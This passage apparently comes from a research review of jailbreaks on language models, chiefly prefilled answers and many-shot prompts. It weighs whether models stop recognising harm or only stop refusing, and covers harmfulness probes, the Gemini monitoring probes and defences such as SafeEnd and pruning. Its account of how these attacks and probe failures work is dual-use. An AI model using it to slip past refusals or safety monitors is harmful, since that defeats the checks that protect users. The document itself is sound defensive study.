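| Qwen2.5-7B, *HARC* | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Ordinary refusal training also produced much of the drop in attack success, but it made the models refuse many more harmless requests. *HARC* lowered both attack success and refusals of harmless requests. But someone who can retrain the model can undo this protection with about 160 harmful examples, and the four test attacks did not include many-shot jailbreaks or gradual escalations like Crescendo.

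These results are only modest evidence that disregard caused the original failures. The loss adds two separate terms, and neither makes the refusal signal depend on the harmfulness signal. The two directions did become more closely aligned in the trained layers, which *HARC* attributes to repeated cycles of training and recomputing the directions. But the method also raises the harmfulness signal directly, so it could help with recognition failures too.

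CodeAttack remained the hardest attack to prevent. *HARC* says this is because the training strengthens existing signals, and CodeAttack prompts produce almost none. The loss doesn't quite support this explanation, since the cosine between two vectors changes fastest when they are at right angles. The training data may matter more. The harmful examples came from a general public collection, so the model may have had little chance to learn that disguised code could be harmful.

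### When the attacker supplies the start of the answer

In another kind of jailbreak, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. Kwon tested this attack on several small open models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 1.00 to 0.03, although a probe on the last token of the prompt separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.996. The probe's average harm score was 0.975 for the harmful requests that the model answered under attack, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

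The attack could not have changed this signal, so the result is not evidence that the signal survives jailbreaks. The probe reads a hidden state that the model computes before it reaches the attacker's words, and later tokens cannot affect earlier states. The reading is therefore identical with and without the attack, as Kwon points out. The same is true of the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. The experiment does show that the model had a strong harmfulness signal for requests it went on to answer, so a weak signal cannot explain its compliance.

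The strength of the signal may still matter when the attack is weaker. With a less effective opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. The harm probe predicted which requests the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. This is better than chance, but the sample is small and the requests differed in other ways.

Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction during the attack. With the best settings, the model refused 71 to 83 percent of harmful requests, but also 40 to 50 percent of benign ones. A signal that detects harm very well can therefore still be a poor way to control refusal.

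Adding the direction only in the response caused far fewer refusals of benign requests than adding it at every token, with a smaller drop in refusals of harmful ones. At one fixed layer and strength, when Kwon added the direction at every token, the model refused 58 percent of harmful requests and 40 percent of benign ones. When Kwon added it only in the response, including the supplied opening, the model refused 48 percent of harmful requests and 12 percent of benign ones. Random directions of the same length restored refusal of 14 percent of harmful requests on average. Kwon's explanation is that adding the direction to a benign request makes the model read the request as harmful, whereas adding it only in the response doesn't change how the model reads the request.

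Adding the direction over the first half of the response window restored refusal in 42 percent of cases, but adding it over the second half did so in only 6 percent, even at twice the strength. This supports *HARC*'s suggestion that a harmfulness signal can arrive too late to stop an answer.

The supplied opening seems to work mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text. When Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the supplied opening, refusals rose from 3 to 24 percent. The same edit cut the rate of harmful content from 64 to 25 percent in a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B without safety training, which had no trained refusal for the attack to suppress. A strong tendency to continue the text may therefore be enough to make a model disregard the harmfulness signal, without a special process that blocks that signal.

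### Attack text before and after the request

Kwon's result doesn't carry over to many-shot or escalation jailbreaks, because their attack text comes before the request. The harmful examples in a many-shot jailbreak, or the earlier messages and replies in an escalation, can change the hidden state at every token of the request, including the last. Token order alone doesn't determine whether the harmfulness signal survives in these contexts, so that has to be tested.

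A suffix attack adds text after the request but within the same user message. It cannot change the hidden state at the last word of the original request, but it can change the state at the end of the message. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the signal survived in the same prompt because they measured it at different tokens.

The roleplay results show that text before a request doesn't always erase the harmfulness signal. Chowdhury and colleagues placed the persona before the request, where it could have changed the request's hidden states, and the difference between harmful and benign requests remained strong. But a persona is much shorter than the hundreds of examples in a many-shot attack, and it doesn't show the assistant repeatedly answering harmful questions. Ball and colleagues did not test many-shot attacks and caution that they may work through different processes.

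## Can a probe trained on short prompts be trusted in a long context?

Researchers usually train harmfulness probes on short prompts, which are easy to label and take little compute to run through a model. A fixed probe is then applied unchanged to long contexts. If its score for a harmful request falls late in a long context, the model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or the hidden states may have shifted so that the probe no longer measures harmfulness. A refitted probe, trained anew on hidden states from the long contexts, can help distinguish these cases.

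### Shift, rotation and loss

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. On short prompts, harmful requests average (2, 0), harmless requests average (0, 0), and every request lies within 0.1 of its group's average on each axis. A probe that flags any request whose first number is above 1 makes no mistakes on these prompts. The table shows three things that could happen to the two groups late in a long context.

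| Change | Harmful average | Harmless average | Harmful requests flagged | AUROC of fixed probe | AUROC of refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | (0.8, 0) | (−1, 0) | None | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Loss | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In all three cases, the fixed probe goes from flagging every harmful request to flagging none, so its detection rate can't be used to distinguish the cases. After the shift, harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, and lowering the threshold to 0 would restore detection. After the rotation, harmful and harmless requests differ along the second axis, which the fixed probe ignores but a refitted probe can use. After the loss, harmful and harmless requests coincide, so no probe can separate them.

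The AUROC of a refitted probe on requests it wasn't trained on therefore distinguishes a loss from a shift or a rotation, and the AUROC of the fixed probe then distinguishes a shift from a rotation. Both measurements need harmless and harmful requests in the same long context.

A high score can mislead too. If the context moved both groups to (1.8, 0), the fixed probe would flag every harmful request, but also every harmless one. Researchers who tested only harmful requests would wrongly conclude that the signal had survived.

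Like any probe, a refitted one can miss information that is present or find information that the model doesn't use. For instance, after a rotation, the model's later layers might still depend on the first axis, as the fixed probe does. The difference on the second axis would then have no effect on the answer.

### Shifts and rotations in real models

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found something close to a shift. They trained a harmfulness score for Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary prompts and tested it unchanged on other kinds. The score uses the model's attention patterns instead of its hidden states, but it raises the same problem. On WildJailbreak, a collection that includes jailbreak prompts, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850. F1 fell much further, from 0.925 to 0.559. F1 combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms at one threshold, and a perfect detector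 scores 1. Changing only the threshold raised F1 to 0.664.

The same study shows why it is risky to compare successful attacks with failed ones. Luo and colleagues wrapped 100 harmful requests in jailbreak text, and 27 of the attacks succeeded. The successful attacks mostly scored lower for harmfulness than the failed ones (as a predictor of success, the score had an AUROC of 0.220). This could be recognition failure, but some requests may also score low from the start and be easier to get answered. The same pattern appeared among plain requests with no jailbreak, though only five of those succeeded. Low starting scores don't fully explain the pattern, because it remained after the researchers adjusted for each request's plain score. Still, a long-context study should compare each request with the same request asked alone. In a separate test with many-shot prompts, the score barely predicted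 success (AUROC 0.48).

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a more extreme change than the rotation in the example. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, then replayed ready-made conversations to the model. In one, the assistant first describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe's scores for answers to basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but on questions about chakras it now scored false answers as more factual than true ones. In the two-number example, the equivalent would be harmful and harmless requests changing places.

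The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8 percent to zero, so the probe may have detected a real change in how the model treated those statements. Lampinen and colleagues think this change could come from the role the model was playing. Refitting the probe would not show whether the change was real, because a refitted probe could separate the answers in either case. An ethics probe also reversed when the prompt told the model to give the opposite of its real answers. These experiments did not measure the harmfulness of requests, but a many-shot jailbreak also puts the assistant in an unusual role. In that role, the model's treatment of requests close to the harmful examples might change while its treatment of requests on unrelated topics looks stable.

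Other studies of probes have mixed results, so it isn't safe to assume that a fixed probe will either work or fail in a new context. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that detect whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one task often failed on another, but probes trained and tested on the same task still worked, as one would expect if the hidden states had rotated between tasks. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that even an ordinary typo strongly rotates the hidden state at the misspelled token, though the effect fades quickly over later tokens. However, *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a fixed probe that detects when a model mixes up which facts belong to which entity. In all six models, the probe still outperformed the model's own confidence when the prompts contained unfamiliar filler text.

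### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind encountered this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use hidden states from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind trained most of them without any long prompts, on 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The tests included very long prompts that combined a request with whole code repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

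The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. If xⱼ is the hidden state of token j and w holds the learned weights,

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

A long context can make this probe miss an attack without changing any hidden state in the request, because the probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request each score 10 and all other tokens score −1. The average is 4.5 with 20 other tokens and −0.98 with 10,000.

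An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but its weights can still spread over a very long prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed MultiMax, which keeps only the highest value found by each of several learned detectors:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the hidden state of token j after a small neural network transforms it, and vₕ holds the weights of detector h. Irrelevant text can't dilute a maximum, but each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. As a compromise, their preferred design computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. An automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs, also found designs similar to MultiMax.

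The table shows the share of attacks each method missed and the share of harmless prompts it flagged.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
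| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

Training on long prompts solved most of the length problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The window design did almost as well on long attacks without that training. This suggests that the activations near the request usually still showed harm, and that the older probes failed mainly because of how they combined the tokens. A researcher who tried only the averaging probe might have concluded that Gemini stops recognizing attacks in long prompts.

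The result can't be applied directly to many-shot jailbreaks because the filler was computer code, with no examples of an assistant complying. Some test prompts also put the harmful request at the beginning, where later text cannot affect its hidden states. These prompts test whether the probe can find a request, but not whether earlier text weakens the signal.

The new designs helped much less with multi-turn attacks. The window probe missed about a quarter of them, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is not fully solved. The test conversations begin innocently and end with explicitly malicious requests, so harmful meaning scattered over several turns can't explain all the misses. Another design, which uses the highest value of a running average of token scores, missed only 5.4 percent of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 75.4 percent of the harmless conversations. Error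 rates at one threshold don't show how much of the difficulty comes from a shift in scores and how much from a weaker signal.

### Probes that learn surface patterns

A probe can also score well on its own test set without measuring harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's hidden state in seven open models, with general instructions as the harmless examples. The probes correctly classified more than 98 percent of held-out prompts from the same sources, but detected only 0 to 43 percent of harmful requests from two other collections. A shift in the hidden states could explain part of that drop, because the probe's decision boundary is fixed.

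Further tests showed that the probes relied largely on phrasing rather than harmfulness. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while preserving the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, they flagged only 0 to 17 percent. A much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases also did well on the original test, usually with more than 95 percent accuracy.

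This is strong evidence against those probes but weaker evidence about the models, whose hidden states may encode harm as well as form. Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task suggests that some do.

Surface patterns can mislead a probe, especially in long contexts. A many-shot prompt is full of questions phrased like the probe's harmful training examples, which could keep the score high regardless of how the model represents the final request. In an escalating jailbreak, the wording changes from turn to turn, which could contribute to both the falling scores that Bullwinkel and colleagues report and the rising separation that Husieva and Alvarez report.

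### The choice of token can change the answer

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) trained probes on plain harmful and harmless requests. The probes read only the last token of each prompt, and they caught about 95 percent of new harmful requests in each of three models. When Doda put the same requests into jailbreak templates, the rate fell to 72.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 86.9 percent for Mistral-7B and 63.6 percent for OLMo3-7B.

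Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. In all 279 missed prompts where the original request could be located, the probes flagged the request's own tokens. But when Doda took the highest score anywhere in the prompt, the probes also flagged every harmless prompt in XSTest. A high score at one token is therefore weak evidence that the model recognized the harm there and that the signal faded by the last token, unless harmless requests in the same templates score lower at that token.

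A method that follows the whole sequence did better than last-token probes. Doda fitted one statistical model to the token-by-token paths of harmful prompts and another to those of harmless prompts, then classified each new prompt by which model fitted it better. This caught about 90 to 95 percent of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed, while flagging 6 to 15 percent of XSTest prompts. But the XSTest prompts have no jailbreak template around them, so the method may partly detect the template.

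The tokens used to build a direction matter, as do the tokens it is applied to. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. After extra training on mathematics or code, these models often answered harmful requests because they reasoned that the user might have an innocent purpose, such as testing security. For one of these models, s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach built a harmfulness direction by comparing hidden states when the model was told to classify every request as unsafe with hidden states when it was told to classify every request as safe.

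They built one direction from the tokens of the model's answers and another from the tokens of the prompts, then scored the last prompt token of the same harmful requests on each. The answer-token direction gave negative scores, as if the requests were safe, while the prompt-token direction gave strongly positive scores.

The sign of such a score doesn't by itself show whether a request is harmful, because zero may not lie halfway between harmful and harmless requests. In the toy calculation at the start of this reference, the midpoint was 2.3, so a positive score of 1 would still fall on the harmless side. Changes in the score were more consistent in Yong and Bach's study, where the harmfulness score dropped with both directions when the model's reasoning reached a sentence that excused the request.

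In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which tokens matter for refusal. They took 40 pairs of requests that differed in one key term, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They copied hidden states from the harmful request into the model while it processed the harmless one, a few layers and one position at a time, and checked whether it refused. Copying had the strongest effect in the middle layers, just after the harmful word. The effect weakened at later positions and only partly recovered at the last token of the prompt.

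In the bomb example, the token just after the harmful word is the question mark that ends the request, so the finding fits Zhao and colleagues' evidence that harmfulness is clearest there. Hu and colleagues call this a refusal signal, but copying a whole hidden state also copies its harmfulness signal, and either could cause a refusal. Their prompts were short too, so the signal could be strongest at a different position after hundreds of examples.

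### Controls for a long-context study

These results suggest five controls for any study that measures the harmfulness signal late in a long context.

- Harmless requests on the same topics, in the same contexts. Luo and colleagues show what can happen without them. When they converted only the harmful prompts into an encoded string of letters and digits, their score separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.85. When they encoded both groups, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, so the score had been detecting the encoding.

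- Harmless filler of equal length. For a many-shot jailbreak, this means the same number of harmless questions and answers, and for an escalation, an innocent conversation with as many turns. If the signal falls equally in both contexts, the harmful content of the context is probably not the cause.

- Shuffled labels. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a refitted probe can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred training examples. Researchers should train it again with the labels assigned at random and test it on new requests, where the AUROC should be close to 0.5. Luo and colleagues got 0.497 in a check of this kind on a probe that predicted attack success. They also kept all versions of a request together, so that the probe couldn't succeed by remembering a request from training.

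- Readings at several positions. These should include the end of the request, the end of the prompt and the tokens just after the harmful words, with the same positions in the harmless requests for comparison. A signal that is missing at one token may still be present at another.

- An intervention in the long context itself. Lampinen and colleagues found that adding the same direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so a direction that works on short prompts needs a new test. Researchers can add the refitted direction late in the context and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length. They should also run the edit on harmless requests, since an edit that makes the model refuse everything reveals little about harm.

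## Does the harmfulness signal survive many harmful examples in the prompt?

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed increasing numbers of harmful examples before a fixed harmful request. As the number grew, the model's hidden state moved into the region of harmless requests. The shift may have been in the refusal signal, although it looks like a failure to recognize harm.

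### Compliance grows with the number of examples

Anil and colleagues at Anthropic tested many-shot jailbreaks in 2024 on models including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Using 256 examples consistently jailbroke Claude 2.0 on tasks ranging from insulting replies to violent and deceitful content. On yes-or-no questions about malevolent traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples got every model to give the undesirable answers.

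Success rates reveal little when attacks almost never succeed, so the researchers also measured the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful answers. Its average negative logarithm followed a power law in the number of examples n:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α sets how fast extra examples help the attacker, and K is the level the curve approaches as the number of examples grows. If C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the average is 4 with four examples, 1 with 64 and 0.5 with 256, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 2, 37 and 61 percent.

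Safety training mostly changed C. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both made harmful answers less likely when there were no examples, but each added example still helped the attacker at about the same rate. This was true even when Anthropic trained models on prompts with up to ten harmful examples. In the calculation above, if C doubled, an attacker would need four times as many examples, which would still fit in a long enough context window. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α, so they learned faster from the examples.

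Power laws also described how well models learned from examples on unrelated tasks such as trivia and commonsense questions. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that the jailbreak works through in-context learning. If it does, the model may still recognize that a request is harmful but continue the pattern of compliant answers, or it may learn from the examples that such requests are acceptable and so fail to recognize the harm.

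Newer models show the same trend, though some resist better. Chen and colleagues found that the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 63.5 percent with 64 examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 22.0 percent with 32 examples to 39.5 percent with 256. With 256 examples, the success rate reached only 10.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 percent on DeepSeek-V3.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) explains the trend as an accumulation of evidence. In this account, a model can generate text in a harmful or a safe mode, and each example in the prompt shifts the odds between them. If the odds of the harmful mode start at 1 to 1,000 and every harmful example doubles them, they are about even after ten. Harmless examples shift the odds toward the safe mode. In tests on multimodal models, jailbreak success rose with the number of harmful examples,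 their share of all examples and how harmful they were. These odds concern how the model will answer, so a model could switch to the harmful mode and still recognize the final request as harmful.

### Harmless examples can work too

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the harmfulness of the examples may matter much less than this account suggests. They chose 50 clearly harmful requests that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o all refused when asked directly. They then put up to 128,000 tokens of other text before each request and tested several Llama and Qwen models.

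To separate the number of examples from the length of the prompt, they filled prompts of the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. Attack success tracked prompt length much more closely than the number of examples. It first peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell and recovered only near the maximum length, where it rose sharply, so the curves were not smooth power laws.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the harmful examples with ordinary questions and answers. These worked about as well as the harmful ones or better, and better at every length on the Llama models. Even meaningless text worked as well as harmful examples or better on those models. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models were picking up a general tendency to respond and learned little from the harmful content itself.

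This is hard to reconcile with the finding that harmless examples work against the attack. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues began every prompt in their main experiments with a malicious instruction. Even the "harmless" prompts therefore contained an attack, and the filler may only have helped it succeed. When the instruction was safe, the models mostly resisted, although success rose somewhat near the maximum length. Training also matters. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse, harmful examples worked and harmless ones mostly did not, as one would expect. The instruction-tuned version was better at resisting harmful examples but worse at resisting harmless ones. Safety training on harmful many-shot prompts could produce this difference, since it would teach a model to resist those prompts but not long harmless ones.

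Kim and colleagues measured only behaviour, so we can't tell from their results what happened to the harmfulness signal. But the results do show that any study of that signal needs harmless filler of equal length as a control.

### A harmful request drifts toward the harmless region

Chen and colleagues first ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts, giving the models one prompt at a time. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the models' hidden states varied most. Because half the prompts were harmful, these directions largely separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

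Next, they put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and plotted the hidden state at the final token on the same two axes. With one example, the states lay in the harmful region. With 16, they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. The states for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell in order between the two. Both models showed this pattern.

The drift happened much earlier than most of the compliance. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states had fully crossed to the harmless side with 16 examples, yet with 32 examples the attack still failed almost four times in five. Going from 32 to 256 examples then nearly doubled the success rate. So a position on the harmless side of this plot doesn't mean that the model will treat the request as harmless.

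### The comparison with fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as implicit fine-tuning. On this view, harmful examples in the prompt affect the model the way brief training on the same examples would, although its weights don't change.

The argument starts from a way of rewriting what a layer does. Suppose that attention to the context changes a token's vector from a to a + Δ, and that the next step multiplies the vector by weights W. The same output results if the vector stays at a and the weights change instead:

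W(a + Δ) = W′a, where W′ = W + (WΔ)aᵀ / |a|²

If W = 3, a = 2 and Δ = 1, then W(a + Δ) = 9. The new weight W′ = 4.5 gives the same result without Δ, since 4.5 × 2 = 9. This equality is exact for any context, including a page of cake recipes, so it can't show that harmful examples change the effective weights in the same direction as harmful training.

The next step of the argument assumes that they do. Let Z(x) be the hidden state for the request x, and let Lᵢ be the training loss on harmful example i, which is low when the model considers the harmful answer likely. A small training step on N examples would move the hidden state by approximately

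ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σᵢ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ

where η is the step size and the gradients ∇ are taken with respect to the model's weights. For each weight, the formula multiplies how much the loss would change it by how much the hidden state depends on it, then adds up the results.

This is a standard first-order approximation of a small step of real fine-tuning. Applying it to a many-shot prompt requires assuming that reading an example has nearly the same effect as training on it. The hidden state must also change smoothly with the weights, and η must be small enough that the neglected terms don't matter. Chen and colleagues call the derivation a proof that the two processes are equivalent, but they acknowledge in their limitations section that it is an approximation that leaves out details of the architecture and safety training.

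Even under these assumptions, the formula doesn't easily explain why the drift grows. It divides by N, so if 16 examples each push the hidden state equally far in the same direction, their average push equals that of one example. The drift would grow only if η also grew with the number of examples, and then it might not stay small. A more direct test of the theory would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples and compare the change in its hidden states with the drift.

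Even if the comparison holds, it doesn't settle whether recognition fails, because Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning results support a different conclusion from Kabir and Tiganj's.

### Which signal moved?

What the drift means depends heavily on which token Chen and colleagues read. They describe it as the "final token" of the examples and request together, but do not say whether template tokens follow the request. If none do, the final token is the end of the request, where the harmfulness signal usually dominates. If they used the normal chat format, it is the end of the prompt, where the refusal signal usually dominates. In that case, the drift would mainly show that the model was becoming less likely to refuse, which its behaviour had already shown.

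The paper's description of the harmful region doesn't resolve this, because it says the region both contains inputs the model associates with harm and triggers refusal. In the short prompts used to fit the axes, the harmful requests were mostly the ones the model would refuse, so the axes can't separate harmfulness from refusal.

The measurement also may not carry over from short prompts to long ones. The two axes work like a fixed probe, so a shift, a rotation or a loss of the signal could each move harmful requests to the harmless side. Two axes capture only a small part of a hidden state with thousands of numbers, so harmful and harmless requests could still differ strongly in a direction that the plot leaves out. The published plot follows only a harmful request, so it doesn't show whether harmless requests moved equally far.

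Some of the drift may have nothing to do with harm. Anthropic found that when many-shot prompts replaced the normal user and assistant tags with unusual labels, the model's internal representations of those labels gradually came to resemble those of the real tags. So a long series of examples can change hidden states just because the model is learning the format. Without harmless examples for comparison, researchers can't tell how much of the drift comes from learning the format.

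For these reasons, the drift is compatible with recognition failure but doesn't establish it.

### One refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues also used their theory to design a defence called SafeEnd. It follows the user's request with one fixed example of an assistant refusing a harmful request. They reason that if harmful examples act like harmful training, an example of a refusal should push the model back toward refusing.

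The table shows the success rate of many-shot jailbreaks on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

| Model | No defence | With SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper labels these as results for 32 examples, but elsewhere it gives the same undefended rates for Llama with 64 examples and for Qwen at the top of its range, so the number of examples is unclear. SafeEnd kept attack success on both models at or below 4.2 percent from 32 to 256 examples. It also had little effect on harmless requests that sound dangerous. On XSTest, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0 to 9.2 percent, while a defence that retrained the model raised it to 28.0 percent.

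Chen and colleagues describe SafeEnd as moving the request's hidden state back to the safe region:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

In models like Llama and Qwen, this can't happen at the request itself, because the added refusal comes after it. The second term is therefore exactly zero at every token of the request. SafeEnd prevents nearly all the attacks without changing whatever effect the harmful examples had on the harmfulness signal at those tokens.

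Jailbreaks succeed much less often when the refusal comes late in the context. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 58.0 percent with the refusal at the start, 42.5 percent with it in the middle and 4.2 percent with it at the end. Anthropic had found something similar on Claude 2.0, where placing refusals before 205 harmful examples reduced the success rate only from 61 to 54 percent. The implicit fine-tuning formula doesn't predict this effect, because it adds up the effects of the examples and a sum is the same in any order.

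Only the two earlier positions could change how the model reads the request, and they work worst. This suggests that the defence acts mainly after the model has read the request, which is what we'd expect if the model had registered the harm and only its refusal had failed. However, later tokens can attend to the request again, so the model might also recognize the harm for the first time after seeing the refusal. Or it might copy the most recent answer. Copying can't fully explain the result, since models with SafeEnd still answered ordinary questions about as well as before (Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems went from 78.1 to 77.8). But those questions didn't follow a long series of harmful examples. A useful test would put harmful and harmless requests after the same harmful examples, with SafeEnd in place. If the model refused only the harmful ones, it could still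 tell them apart at that point in the context.

Anthropic also tested a plain-language warning placed both before and after the prompt. It cut the jailbreak's success rate from 61 to 2 percent, far more than the refusals at the start did. This too suggests that the model could still use information about the harm when text late in the prompt led it to do so.

### Removing the weights that produce harmful answers

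Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, approached many-shot jailbreaks from the other end. They looked for the weights that a model uses to write harmful answers and set them to zero, a procedure known as pruning. For each weight W, they estimated the effect of removal with the score

I = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on a harmful answer. Setting W to zero changes the loss by about −I, so a negative score means that the model would find the harmful answer less likely without that weight. If W = 0.5 and the gradient is −2, the score is −1 and removing the weight raises the loss by about 1. The researchers pruned the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This came to about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the model, or very roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights out of 8 billion.

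They then tested the pruned models with up to 256 harmful examples in the prompt. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, based on both willingness and useful detail. Each request had three attempts, and only the most harmful answer counted.

| Examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B, pruned | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
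| 0 | 0.080 | 0.001 | 0.078 | 0.006 | 0.103 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.004 | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.143 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.150 | 0.044 |
| 16 | 0.218 | 0.245 | 0.171 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.037 |
| 64 | 0.429 | 0.276 | 0.212 | 0.016 | 0.166 | 0.035 |
| 256 | 0.425 | 0.239 | 0.286 | 0.021 | 0.240 | 0.013 |

In both Qwen models, pruning almost eliminated the effect of the examples, so the growth in harmful answers depends on a small set of weights that help produce them. Pruned models also refuse more often, so some of the drop may come from stronger refusal. But pruning still sharply reduced harmful answers in separate tests that disabled refusal.

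Pruning protected Llama against prompts with up to four harmful examples, but with 16 the pruned model was no more resistant than the original. Pruning had cut Llama's score by at least 88 percent under three other kinds of attack, so many-shot prompts seem to give this model another way to produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues found that fine-tuning pruned models on 30 harmful examples also restored much of the ability they had lost. The Llama result therefore offers some support for comparing many-shot prompts to fine-tuning, but the Qwen result doesn't, because the pruned Qwen models barely responded to 256 examples.

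The pruned models still largely recognized harmful requests. When asked whether a request was harmful, pruned Qwen2.5-14B answered yes for 90 percent of harmful requests and no for 88 percent of harmless ones, compared with 99 and 100 percent before pruning. Pruned Llama still flagged every harmful request, but it answered no for only 68 percent of harmless ones, down from 98 percent. The researchers had to begin these answers with neutral text because the pruned models often refused even to classify a request.

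Orgad and colleagues' results show that recognizing harm and writing harmful answers rely on partly separate weights. This makes it more plausible that a jailbroken model still recognizes a harmful request but answers it anyway. But they tested recognition only on single prompts, so their results don't show whether it survives 256 harmful examples.

They also point out that Llama Guard 3, a common automatic judge, checks whether an answer contains harmful content but not whether it answers the request. A model may repeat harmful material from the examples without answering the request, and the judge can count this as a successful attack. This concern applies to other many-shot studies. Chen and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as their main judge, so some of the successes they report may be repeated material.

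### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the harmfulness and refusal signals separately as harmful examples accumulate and compared the results with those for harmless examples of equal length. *HARC* measured both signals under three short attacks, so the method already exists.

Such an experiment would start with pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. Each request would appear after 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples, in three versions of the context:

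- harmful questions that the assistant answers
- harmless questions that the assistant answers
- harmful questions that the assistant refuses

All three versions should have the same number of tokens and no malicious instruction. The third version separates the effect of reading a lot of harmful text from the effect of seeing an assistant comply. At each step, the researchers would measure the harmfulness signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, using both fixed and refitted probes.

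| Explanation | Separation of harmful from harmless requests at the end of request | Refusal signal at the end of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition failure | Falls after compliant harmful examples, much less in the other two contexts | Falls |
| Disregard | Stays high in all three contexts | Falls after compliant harmful examples |
| Effect of length | Falls about equally in all three contexts | May fall in all three contexts |

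The comparison should also cover individual requests, since an average could hide a mixture of cases. With 64 examples, for instance, a model might answer some requests and refuse others. If the harmfulness signal had dropped much more for the answered requests than for the refused ones, relative to the same requests asked alone, the better explanation for those answers would be that the model failed to recognize the harm. If both groups kept the signal and differed only in the refusal signal, the better explanation would be that the model recognized the harm but disregarded it.

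## Does the harmfulness signal survive escalation over many turns?

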